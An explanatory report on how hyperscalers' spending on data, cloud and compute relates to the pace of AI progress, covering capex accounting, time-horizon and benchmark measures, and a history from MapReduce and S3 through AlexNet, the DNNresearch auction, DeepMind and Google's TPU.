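# Big technology companies' spending on AI, cloud computing and data, and its effect on the pace of AI development

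## What the companies spend on, and how the pace of AI is measured

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook) and Oracle are known as hyperscalers because they run data centres on a scale that few other companies approach. Google and Amazon built the first such systems in the early 2000s for web search and online shopping. From about 2012, the large technology companies spent a growing share of their money on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In April 2026, four of the hyperscalers told investors to expect roughly $700 billion of capital spending that year, nearly double the 2025 total, according to om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers' AI Spend* (2026). AI systems improved greatly over the same years. It is hard to determine how much of that improvement, if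 any, the spending caused, partly because neither spending nor progress is a single quantity.

### Big data and the cloud

"Big data" was a popular term in the late 2000s and early 2010s for collections of data too large for one computer or an ordinary database, such as search logs, clicks, purchases and uploaded photographs. Engineers split each collection across thousands of cheap machines, had each machine process its share, and then combined the results. Companies that did this built up the huge stores of records and large numbers of computers that machine learning later needed.

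Cloud computing is the business of renting out fleets of servers. A customer who needs a hundred servers for an afternoon can rent them by the hour, or even the second. Software divides each machine among several customers, so the owner can keep it busy when one of them isn't using it. The owner pays for the hardware up front, whether or not customers use it, so profit depends on keeping it in use. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that yearly revenue at Azure, its cloud service, had passed $100 billion, and that when its engineers got more capacity from existing machines, customers bought it within the quarter. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control 58% of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by CIO Dive.

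### Five kinds of money

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last, such as land, buildings, power equipment, servers and chips. Microsoft reported $41 billion of capex in the quarter to June 2026. Roughly two thirds went on processors, including general-purpose chips (CPUs) and the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Microsoft treats processors as short-lived assets. The rest went on long-lived assets such as data-centre sites.

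Operating costs are a firm's running costs, such as wages and electricity. They include much of the research and development (R&D) budget, which overlaps with capex. Microsoft's operating expenses rose 10% in the same quarter, which Amy Hood, its finance chief, attributed to research computing capacity, talent and data. If the company bought a research server last year as capex, part of its price is counted this year as a research cost, so adding the R&D budget to capex counts some of that server twice.

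An equity stake is a share in another company. Microsoft holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, two independent frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general AI models), and it booked a $3.2 billion gain on the Anthropic stake that quarter. The gain came from a rise in the value of the shares and did not fund any data centres. Cash that a cloud company invests in a developer can help fund them, because developers spend much of their money on computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same dollar can therefore appear as the cloud company's investment, then as the developer's computing bill and the cloud company's revenue, and again as capex when the cloud company buys chips to serve the contract.

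Multi-year commitments, whether made by a company or by its customers, extend into later years and should not be added to one year's capex. The investors' newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*, cites the company's annual filing for $329.1 billion of leases, mainly on data centres, that Microsoft had signed but that had not begun by 30 June 2026. They start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. Microsoft's business customers had themselves contracted for $678 billion of its services, and the company expected to record only about 30% of that as revenue within a year.

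### A $30 billion order of servers

Suppose a company buys $30 billion of servers in January, pays at once and expects to use them for five years. Its cash capex for the year is $30 billion. Accountants spread the cost over the servers' working life, so the yearly charge against profit, called depreciation, is $6 billion for five years if the instalments are equal. Free cash flow, which Epoch AI defines as cash from operations minus cash capex, falls by the full $30 billion in the first year, so a company can report rising profits while its free cash flow disappears.

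Instead of buying machines, a company can lease them or rent capacity from a cloud company. A finance lease is much like borrowing to buy the machines, and the company pays little cash at signing.

| How the company gets the servers | Cash capex, year one | Capex including new finance leases, year one | Charge against profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them | $30 billion | $30 billion | $6 billion a year for five years |
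| Takes a five-year finance lease | Almost nothing | $30 billion | About $6 billion a year, plus interest |
| Rents capacity from a cloud company | Nothing | Nothing | The rental bill, as the company uses the capacity |

When the company rents servers, the cloud company has to buy them, so the $30 billion is part of the cloud company's capital spending. Adding a developer's rental bill to its cloud company's capital spending counts the same servers twice.

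Companies also differ in what they include in the total. Epoch AI found that, on their earnings calls, Microsoft counts new finance leases and equipment it has not yet paid for, Meta counts the principal it repays on finance leases, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash. FactSet (2026), a financial-data company, put the cash capex of five hyperscalers at over $690 billion for their 2026 fiscal years. Its figure for calendar 2026, based on guidance that includes finance leases and customers' prepayments, was close to $800 billion.

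Even a single company's capex figure can change when its investment plans haven't. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the working life it assumes for its buildings from 15 years to 25. US accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least three quarters of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the change turned many future data-centre leases into operating leases, which count as rent and are excluded from capex. Microsoft's capex guidance for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, and the company said that its investment expectations were otherwise unchanged. Rising prices, by contrast, inflate the figure, and om.co reported that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the original $190 billion.

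The companies do not disclose how much of their capex goes to AI. Amazon's also pays for its retail warehouses, and many cloud servers run payrolls and websites. Not all AI chips are used for frontier models either. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta's AI computing was split about evenly between frontier work and the recommender systems that pick posts and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that the five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The institute calls these estimates tentative, but they are a good reason not to treat total capex as a research budget.

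### Compute

This report focuses on the compute that the money buys, meaning computing capacity or the work it does. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They usually measure capacity against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% of that speed would do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI converts mixed fleets of chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds, which is rough because real workloads seldom reach the peak.

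Developers use training compute to produce the models they release and experimental compute to test ideas, most of which never reach a product. They use inference compute to run finished models for users. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) groups training and experimental compute as R&D compute and excludes inference. Running a chatbot may bring in revenue that pays for the next model, but it does not itself improve that model.

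### Measuring progress

Growth in training compute is the measure most closely tied to spending, but it is the least direct measure of how fast AI is improving, because compute is an input. A developer can waste a large training run or, with skill, achieve a lot with a small one. Outsiders also have little data on how much compute the leading closed models have used since early 2025.

Algorithmic efficiency, the other input to AI progress, is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Whitfill and colleagues write it as a multiplier, A, on training compute, C. If better methods double A, a run on the old budget performs like a run with twice the compute. Researchers infer A rather than observing it directly, typically by comparing the compute that older and newer models needed for the same score. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else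 that changed between those models, such as cleaner training data.

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, though some tasks have only an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

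An agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent can do half of every kind of two-hour job. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

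Estimates for individual models are uncertain. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all of the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3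 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious worry is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while most paid work has neither. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks that because of this and a small, biased sample of human testers, we can learn almost nothing from the chart about AI replacing workers. That seems too strong if the chart is used to measure change over time within software, but it is a fair warning about the absolute numbers, since METR itself later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

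METR's older task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

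The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different route and merges many existing benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%; with a slope of 1, a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never sat the same test become comparable through other models that overlap with both.

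The index's drawback is that it assumes one number can describe a model, which the paper states is not possible. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index is also skewed toward the skills its benchmarks emphasize. When Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up in AI progress, the three measures that showed one relied heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier.

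### What "faster" means

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has units that represent the same amount everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. More data will not fix this. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index matches the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, and that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. That is a straight line on their index, but when converted into time horizons, the same models improve exponentially, by more than sevenfold every year. Saying that AI is improving "twice as fast" therefore has a meaning only on a specified scale.

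People also use "faster" to describe releases and adoption, not just capability. Release dates can lag behind training. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them on 5 November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone left room to argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models removed that room. As for adoption, Microsoft had sold over 30 million paid seats of Copilot, its office assistant, by July 2026, but a discount or a sales drive can raise that number without any change in the underlying model.

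### Which way the causation runs

A correlation between spending and capability doesn't show how much slower AI would have improved if the companies had spent less. Money pays for larger training runs and more experiments, but progress also attracts money. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the next year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which let it rent more compute. Measurements of progress also influence spending. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors pore over METR's chart, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping its curve going. If every advance had come from good ideas that cost little, and investors had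 only chased the results, a plot of capability against capital spending would still slope upwards.

Time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but this alone does not show that one caused the other. To make a causal claim, Whitfill and colleagues assume that capability depends only on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves only through experimental compute. Under these assumptions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They call the second assumption contestable, since researchers (or AI systems doing research) might find better methods without more chips.

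They also made a comparison closer to an experiment, between small and large models in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept the training methods nearly constant. More compute lengthened the time horizon, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic scales with some levelling off at the top, but they do not consider the result decisive. Reverse causation is not much of a concern here, but the comparison covers only training compute under a fixed recipe. It does not show how much sooner researchers find a better recipe when they have more money for experiments.

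## 2003 to 2012: data and cloud systems built for search, shopping and advertising

Revenue from search and online shopping paid for the machines, software and years of engineering experience that machine-learning researchers at Google and Amazon later used.

### Google's clusters of cheap machines

A search engine has to store a copy of much of the web and read through it again whenever engineers rebuild the index. In the early 2000s Google spread this work over thousands of inexpensive PCs and accepted that some of them would always be broken. *The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) describes how the company stored its data on these machines. The system cuts each file into chunks of 64 megabytes and normally keeps three copies of every chunk on different machines. One computer, the master, holds a list of where the chunks are. A program that needs a chunk gets its location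 from the master and then fetches the data directly from a machine that has a copy, so the heavy traffic bypasses the master. The list takes less than 64 bytes per chunk. For 300 terabytes, roughly the size of Google's largest clusters at the time, the list takes about 300 megabytes, which fits in one machine's memory.

Storing the data was half of the problem. The other half was getting thousands of machines to work on it together, and Google's answer was a software library called MapReduce. A programmer writes two short functions, "map" and "reduce", and the library does the rest. Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, use the example of counting how often each word occurs in a large collection of documents:

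1. The library splits the documents into pieces of 16 to 64 megabytes and starts copies of the program on many machines. One copy acts as the master and hands out tasks to the others, the workers.
2. A worker with a map task reads its piece and writes down each word with a 1 beside it. "The cat saw the dog" becomes (the, 1), (cat, 1), (saw, 1), (the, 1), (dog, 1).
3. The worker sorts these pairs into numbered bins with a formula that depends only on the word. Every "the", on whichever machine it turned up, therefore goes into a bin with the same number.
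4. A worker with a reduce task collects one bin from all the machines and sorts it, so that identical words sit next to each other.
5. It adds up the 1s for each word and writes the total to a file.

The master tries to give each map task to a machine that already stores a copy of its input data, because the network was slow compared with the disks. Google's engineers often divided a job into 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks for 2,000 machines. If a worker stops responding, the master gives its tasks to other machines, and because the tasks are so small, the breakdown delays the job only slightly. Dean and Ghemawat tested this by killing 200 of 1,746 worker processes in the middle of sorting a terabyte of data, and the job took only 5% longer. Slow machines caused longer delays than failed ones. Near the end of a job, the master therefore starts duplicates of the unfinished tasks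 and uses whichever copy finishes first. Without these duplicates, the same sort took 44% longer.

Google rewrote its search indexing with MapReduce, which cut one stage from about 3,800 lines of code to 700. By January 2008, the company was running 100,000 MapReduce jobs a day on more than 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of data (Dean and Ghemawat, 2008). It was already using MapReduce for large-scale machine learning in 2004, as well as for reporting popular queries and grouping news stories. Google's search business paid for the machines, and an engineer could try an idea on a thousand of them within half an hour.

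### Amazon's rented storage and servers

Amazon had a similar problem with its shop. In 2005 its engineers found that most of the site's stored data was files such as product pictures and videos, which needed cheap, reliable storage more than they needed a conventional database. Existing products could not grow large enough, according to All Things Distributed's *Happy 15th Birthday Amazon S3* (2021), on the blog of Amazon's technology chief. In March 2006 the company opened its Simple Storage Service (S3) to outsiders, offering any developer the same storage infrastructure that it used itself, according to its press release, *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006). Its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which the Computer History Museum's *2006* dates to the same year, let small companies and individuals rent machines to run their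 own programs.

When Amazon launched its S3 storage service in 2006, it charged 15 cents per gigabyte a month, plus 20 cents for each gigabyte transferred, with no minimum fee. A start-up could store 100 gigabytes for $15 a month without buying a disk. *Our Origins*, by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), traces the idea to the company's own experience of how hard and expensive it was to run such equipment. An analyst quoted at the launch in ADTmag's *Amazon Puts out the Storage Infrastructure Welcome Mat* (2006) said Amazon had spent ten years building a platform and had noticed that it could charge for access. The two explanations are compatible, and either way, paying customers gave Amazon a reason to build far more capacity than its retail business needed. Developers had stored over 800 million objects in S3 by August 2006, according to eWeek's *Amazons Banks Rise with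 Online Storage Content* (2006). By 2026, AWS counted more than 500 trillion, and storage cost about 2 cents per gigabyte.

### More data or better methods

By the time these systems existed, some researchers believed that the quickest way to improve a program that learns from examples was to give it more examples. The best-known early evidence came from Microsoft, which wanted a better grammar checker. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied how programs choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". They picked this task partly because the training data was free. Writers of well-edited text have nearly always chosen the right word, so a researcher can blank it out and use it as the answer.

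Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem. They trained four learning methods on growing portions of it and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Combining the methods by a vote, a popular way to improve accuracy, helped with small collections but lowered accuracy with the largest. Banko and Brill suggested that the field should spend less time and money comparing algorithms and more collecting data.

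Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), turned this into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They thought human language was too messy to be described by anything as neat as a law of physics, and that a simple model with enormous amounts of text would do better than an elegant theory. Memorising examples, in their view, is a good policy for anyone who has enough of them. They pointed to speech recognition and machine translation, where examples exist in bulk without anyone paying for labels because people already transcribe and translate for their own reasons.

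This belief suited Google, which had more text than almost anyone. It also rested on tasks where correct answers are available without anyone having to label the data. Banko and Brill had tested what happens without such answers. They started with a million correctly labelled words and had ten trained programs label more text, keeping only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of this automatically labelled text, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, it was 98.8%. Beyond a certain amount, the bias in the examples the programs had picked outweighed the benefit of having more of them.

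### The data feedback loop

A company with a popular product gets new data every day from the people who use it. If someone types "resturant" into a search engine, gets poor results and retypes it as "restaurant", the company gets an example of a spelling mistake and its correction without paying anyone to write it. With millions of these pairs, it can correct other users' spelling automatically. Better results attract more users, whose searches provide more corrections to learn from. A shop can similarly use records of what earlier customers bought together to decide what to recommend.

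Advertising kept this loop going. Google earned nearly all of its revenue from advertisers in these years, so it could offer search for free and collect data from people who would not have paid for it. The income also paid for the machines that stored the logs. Clicks on advertisements were useful data too, since they showed which advertisements suited which queries, and better matches brought in more money.

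The loop is weaker than it sounds. If each tenfold increase in data adds the same gain, a search engine with ten times as many users as its rival is only one gain ahead, and it needs ten times as many again for the next, until it runs out of new users. The product also skews the data, because users can click only on what the page shows them, and more of these clicks may reinforce an old mistake, much as the automatic labels did in Banko and Brill's experiment. Most importantly for AI, the data is about a particular product. A billion clicks on shoe advertisements can make a company very good at selling shoes without teaching a program anything about what a shoe looks like. Much of the most useful material, including web pages and photographs, was also never private.

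### Two neural networks in 2012

In 2012 researchers presented two image-recognition experiments that can be used to check how much a company's data and machines were worth. Both used neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units ("neurons"). Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called parameters, until the network does its task well.

Google's experiment tested whether a network could learn to recognise objects from unlabelled images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained the network to reproduce each frame from its own internal description of it, with a penalty that kept most neurons inactive at any one time. Each copy of the network was so large that it needed 169 machines, and five copies trained in parallel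 on different parts of the data. The machines had to exchange updates continually, which MapReduce was not suited to, so the team wrote new software called DistBelief.

Afterwards the team looked for neurons that responded to particular things. The best face neuron distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "not a face" every time. Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77% respectively. When the team removed pictures containing faces from the training data, the best face neuron did no better than a simple filter, so the network had learned to recognize faces from the videos.

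The second experiment came from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network that became famous as AlexNet. The three researchers trained it on labeled photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, using two gaming graphics cards. Such cards do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network needs. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. Google's network learned separate detectors for each position, which is one reason it had so many more parameters.

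| | Google's YouTube network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Main training data | 10 million video frames without labels | 1.2 million photographs with labels |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 60 million |
| Hardware | 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores | Two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards |
| Training time | Three days | Five to six days |
| Correct first guesses, about 10,000 ImageNet categories | 19.2% | 32.6% |

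The last row comes from versions that each team trained further or adapted for that test, and the teams split the pictures differently, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from the Toronto group's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

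Comparing Google's network with the Toronto group's is not quite fair, because Le and colleagues wanted to know what a network could learn without labels. Developers later applied that idea to text with great success. On the full set of 22,000 ImageNet categories, Google's network raised the best known accuracy from 9.3% to 15.8%, and first training it without labels accounted for 2.2 of those 6.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from using a large network and labelled pictures, which the Toronto group also did with far less hardware.

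Krizhevsky and colleagues made up for their limited hardware with better methods, and much of their advantage was what is now called algorithmic efficiency. They used a simpler formula for each neuron's output, which made training six times faster in a small test. To stop the network from memorising its training pictures, they cropped and mirrored each one in many ways and switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each training step.

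A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) showed in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* that Google hadn't needed so much hardware for its own experiment either. They worked at Stanford and the chip maker Nvidia, and one of them, Andrew Ng, had also been part of the Google team. They trained networks of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming graphics cards each. Communication between machines was the hard part. A graphics card could compute an update to 250 million parameters in milliseconds, but sending it to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight seconds, so they bought much faster network equipment. The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, put the cost of Google's machines at about $1 million and the cost of the GPU system at about $20,000.

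Coates and colleagues trained a network of 11 billion parameters on 16 machines, but it did worse than their network of 1.8 billion. Its best face neuron scored 86.5%, against 88.2% for the smaller network, and its best cat neuron scored 69.4%, against 73.0%. They concluded that they could now build larger networks than they knew how to use.

The biggest spender did not produce the decisive result of 2012, and more machines alone would not have helped it much. But AlexNet was cheap mainly because others had already paid for what it needed. Gamers' purchases had funded the development of the chips. The photographs came from the public web, and people labelled them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Toronto group also thought computing power mattered. The memory on their cards and the sheer time they were willing to spend on training limited the size of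 the network, and they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Large companies did not have to wait for either, and they soon began buying the research groups that knew how to use them.

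## 2012 to 2017: buying researchers and reorganising around machine learning

When AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the large technology companies had plenty of data and computers but few people who could train neural networks well. Most researchers with that skill worked at universities, and the companies began bidding for them.

### The auction for DNNresearch

Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor behind AlexNet, set up DNNresearch in 2012 with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company had no product and no plans for one. According to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), Google bought it for its research on deep neural networks, which have many layers of neurons. Training such networks is called deep learning.

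*The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) gives the fullest account of the sale. Days after the AlexNet paper appeared, the Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton and his students $12 million for a few years' work. Hinton asked if he could invite other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He then founded the company because he thought large firms would pay far more for an acquisition than for three new employees.

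Hinton ran the auction by email in December 2012, from a hotel room at a research conference in Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton paused the auction for the night. The next day he sold to Google at that price.

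Google therefore paid nearly $15 million for each of three people. Bids were still rising when Hinton ended the auction at $44 million, so at least one company would have paid more. Hinton cared more about finding the right place for the research than about the price, and his bad back ruled out travelling to China. Peter Norvig, a Google research director, told MIT Technology Review that the company had also asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". This was probably a strong attraction, because the memory of two gaming cards had limited the size of AlexNet.

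### DeepMind and its ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The company confirmed the deal but not the price, which AFP (2014), citing other reports, put at between $400 million and $500 million. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of a later book about DeepMind, gives the price as $650 million. Some of the difference may come from confusion between currencies, since British newspapers often reported £400 million, then about $660 million. The review names Elon Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg as the rival bidders, and puts the share of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, at $136 million.

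A month before Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's researchers published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen, so the review's claim that the company had done nothing of note by then is a little harsh. Google was clearly paying for a research group rather than a business, and it let Hassabis keep the group in London and choose its research. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

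As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential. DeepMind would not name the members. The board may have influenced decisions, but nobody outside could check. It is also unclear what its members could have done if Google had overruled them.

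### New laboratories

Other companies hired well-known academics and built laboratories around them. In December 2013 Facebook announced that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the convolutional networks behind AlexNet, would head its new research centre (Braun, 2014). Facebook formed a partnership with New York University, where LeCun taught. According to AFP, the aim was to use the social network's enormous store of data. Amazon set up a machine-learning laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore under Ralf Herbrich, who had worked at Microsoft and Facebook.

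Baidu had lost the auction, but Kai Yu, the researcher who first suggested hiring Hinton, believed the bidding had convinced its executives that deep learning was important. In May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had worked on Google's YouTube network, to run its research from a new laboratory in California.

### McKinsey's estimate for 2016

Acquisitions were a small part of big technology companies' spending on AI. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in *Artificial Intelligence: The Next Digital Frontier?* (2017) that companies and investors put $26 billion to $39 billion into AI in 2016. Technology giants accounted for $20 billion to $30 billion of this. They spent about 90% of that on internal research, development and deployment, and about 10%, or $2 billion to $3 billion, on acquisitions. The rest of the total was mostly venture capital and other outside funding for start-ups.

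Companies did not publish their AI budgets, so McKinsey estimated the total for 35 large high-tech and advanced-manufacturing companies. It calculated AI spending as a share of revenue for some of them and applied that ratio to the whole group. If the companies with usable figures were the keenest on AI, the estimate is too high. "Deployment" is also loosely defined and could include much ordinary product engineering. The figure is a rough guide to the scale of spending. It can't be compared directly with the $700 billion of capital spending planned for 2026, because it includes salaries and excludes data centres that had nothing to do with AI.

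*Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, cited figures from the data firm Quid that put technology giants' spending on AI deals at about $8.5 billion in 2015, roughly four times the 2010 level. McKinsey's estimate for 2016 was about two thirds lower, probably because the two firms counted different deals as AI deals. The 90% share for internal work is more useful, because it suggests that the companies spent far more on putting machine learning to use than on buying start-ups.

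### "AI first"

In April 2016 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told shareholders that computing was moving from a "mobile first" to an "AI first" world. A year later he said Google was rethinking all its products with this in mind. Changes in the company's engineering are better evidence of the shift than these statements. For years, programmers had improved search and translation largely by writing rules and adjusting formulas. Now they increasingly chose a goal, gathered examples from the company's records and trained a neural network to meet it.

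*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) lists what Google was running on its own AI chips in July 2016. About 61% of the chips ran plain layered networks. One of these was RankBrain, which helps order search results and is especially useful for queries Google hasn't seen before. Another 29% ran networks that handle sequences such as sentences, including part of Google's new translation system. Image networks, which had started the boom, used only 5%.

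Advertising gave companies the clearest financial reason to do this work. Google and Facebook often charge advertisers only when somebody clicks, so they need to predict clicks. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and a bank bids $1. If 1% of users would click on the shop's ad and 3% on the bank's, showing the shop's ad earns 2 cents on average and showing the bank's earns 3 cents. Estimating those percentages more accurately raises revenue without adding users. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue, a small improvement could pay for a large research group.

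Microsoft reorganised more openly. In September 2016 it put about 5,000 engineers and researchers into one AI and research group. In March 2018 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, broke up the division that made Windows, the product that had made the company rich. One of the two new engineering groups, Cloud and AI, took over Azure and the core of Windows. This put the people who built data centres and the people who built AI products under one manager and one budget.

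The cloud companies also began to sell other firms machine learning technology they had first built for themselves, as they had done with cloud storage a decade earlier. In 2015, Microsoft and Amazon both opened services that let customers train simple models on their own data. Google, Amazon and Microsoft then offered ready-made models, so a shop could send in a product photograph and get back a list of the objects in it for a fraction of a cent. Customers could also rent graphics chips by the hour to train their own networks.

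### A chip for voice search

Google's engineers discussed using special chips as early as 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity in the company's data centres at almost no extra cost. They changed their minds in 2013 after a forecast that, if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognised their speech would require Google to double its data centres' computing capacity.

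Recognising speech takes far more computation than looking up a typed query. A network with 50 million parameters that runs 100 times for each second of sound would need about 5 billion multiplications per second, or 900 billion for three minutes of speech from one person.

Google therefore designed the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip specialised for running trained neural networks. Most of that work consists of multiplying inputs by the network's parameters and adding up the results, so the designers filled much of the chip with a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers and left out most of the features that help an ordinary processor run many kinds of program. They also used 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for a trained network. Multiplying these can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. The chip went from design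 to use in data centres in 15 months.

The TPU's designers tested it on the Google programs they had built it for. It was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the Intel processor and the Nvidia graphics chip that Google was using at the time, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The graphics chip did poorly partly because it works best on large batches of requests, and Google couldn't delay a user's search while it collected a batch.

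Designing a chip makes sense only for a company that will use large numbers of them. If the design costs $100 million and each chip saves $5,000 compared with buying from a supplier, the company breaks even at 20,000 chips. A university or a start-up would never use that many. The size of Google's existing business therefore gave it access to cheaper computing as well as more of it.

The first TPU did little to speed up research directly, although AlphaGo used it. Google built the chip to run trained networks in its products and kept buying graphics chips for training. In May 2017 the company announced a second version that could also train networks, and said it would rent these chips to cloud customers.

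### 300 million photographs

The companies' data also proved useful for research. Banko and Brill had found in 2001 that each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Google tested the same idea on images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pointed out that researchers had made their networks much larger since AlexNet but were still training them on about a million ImageNet photographs. Sun's team instead used an internal Google collection of 300 million images.

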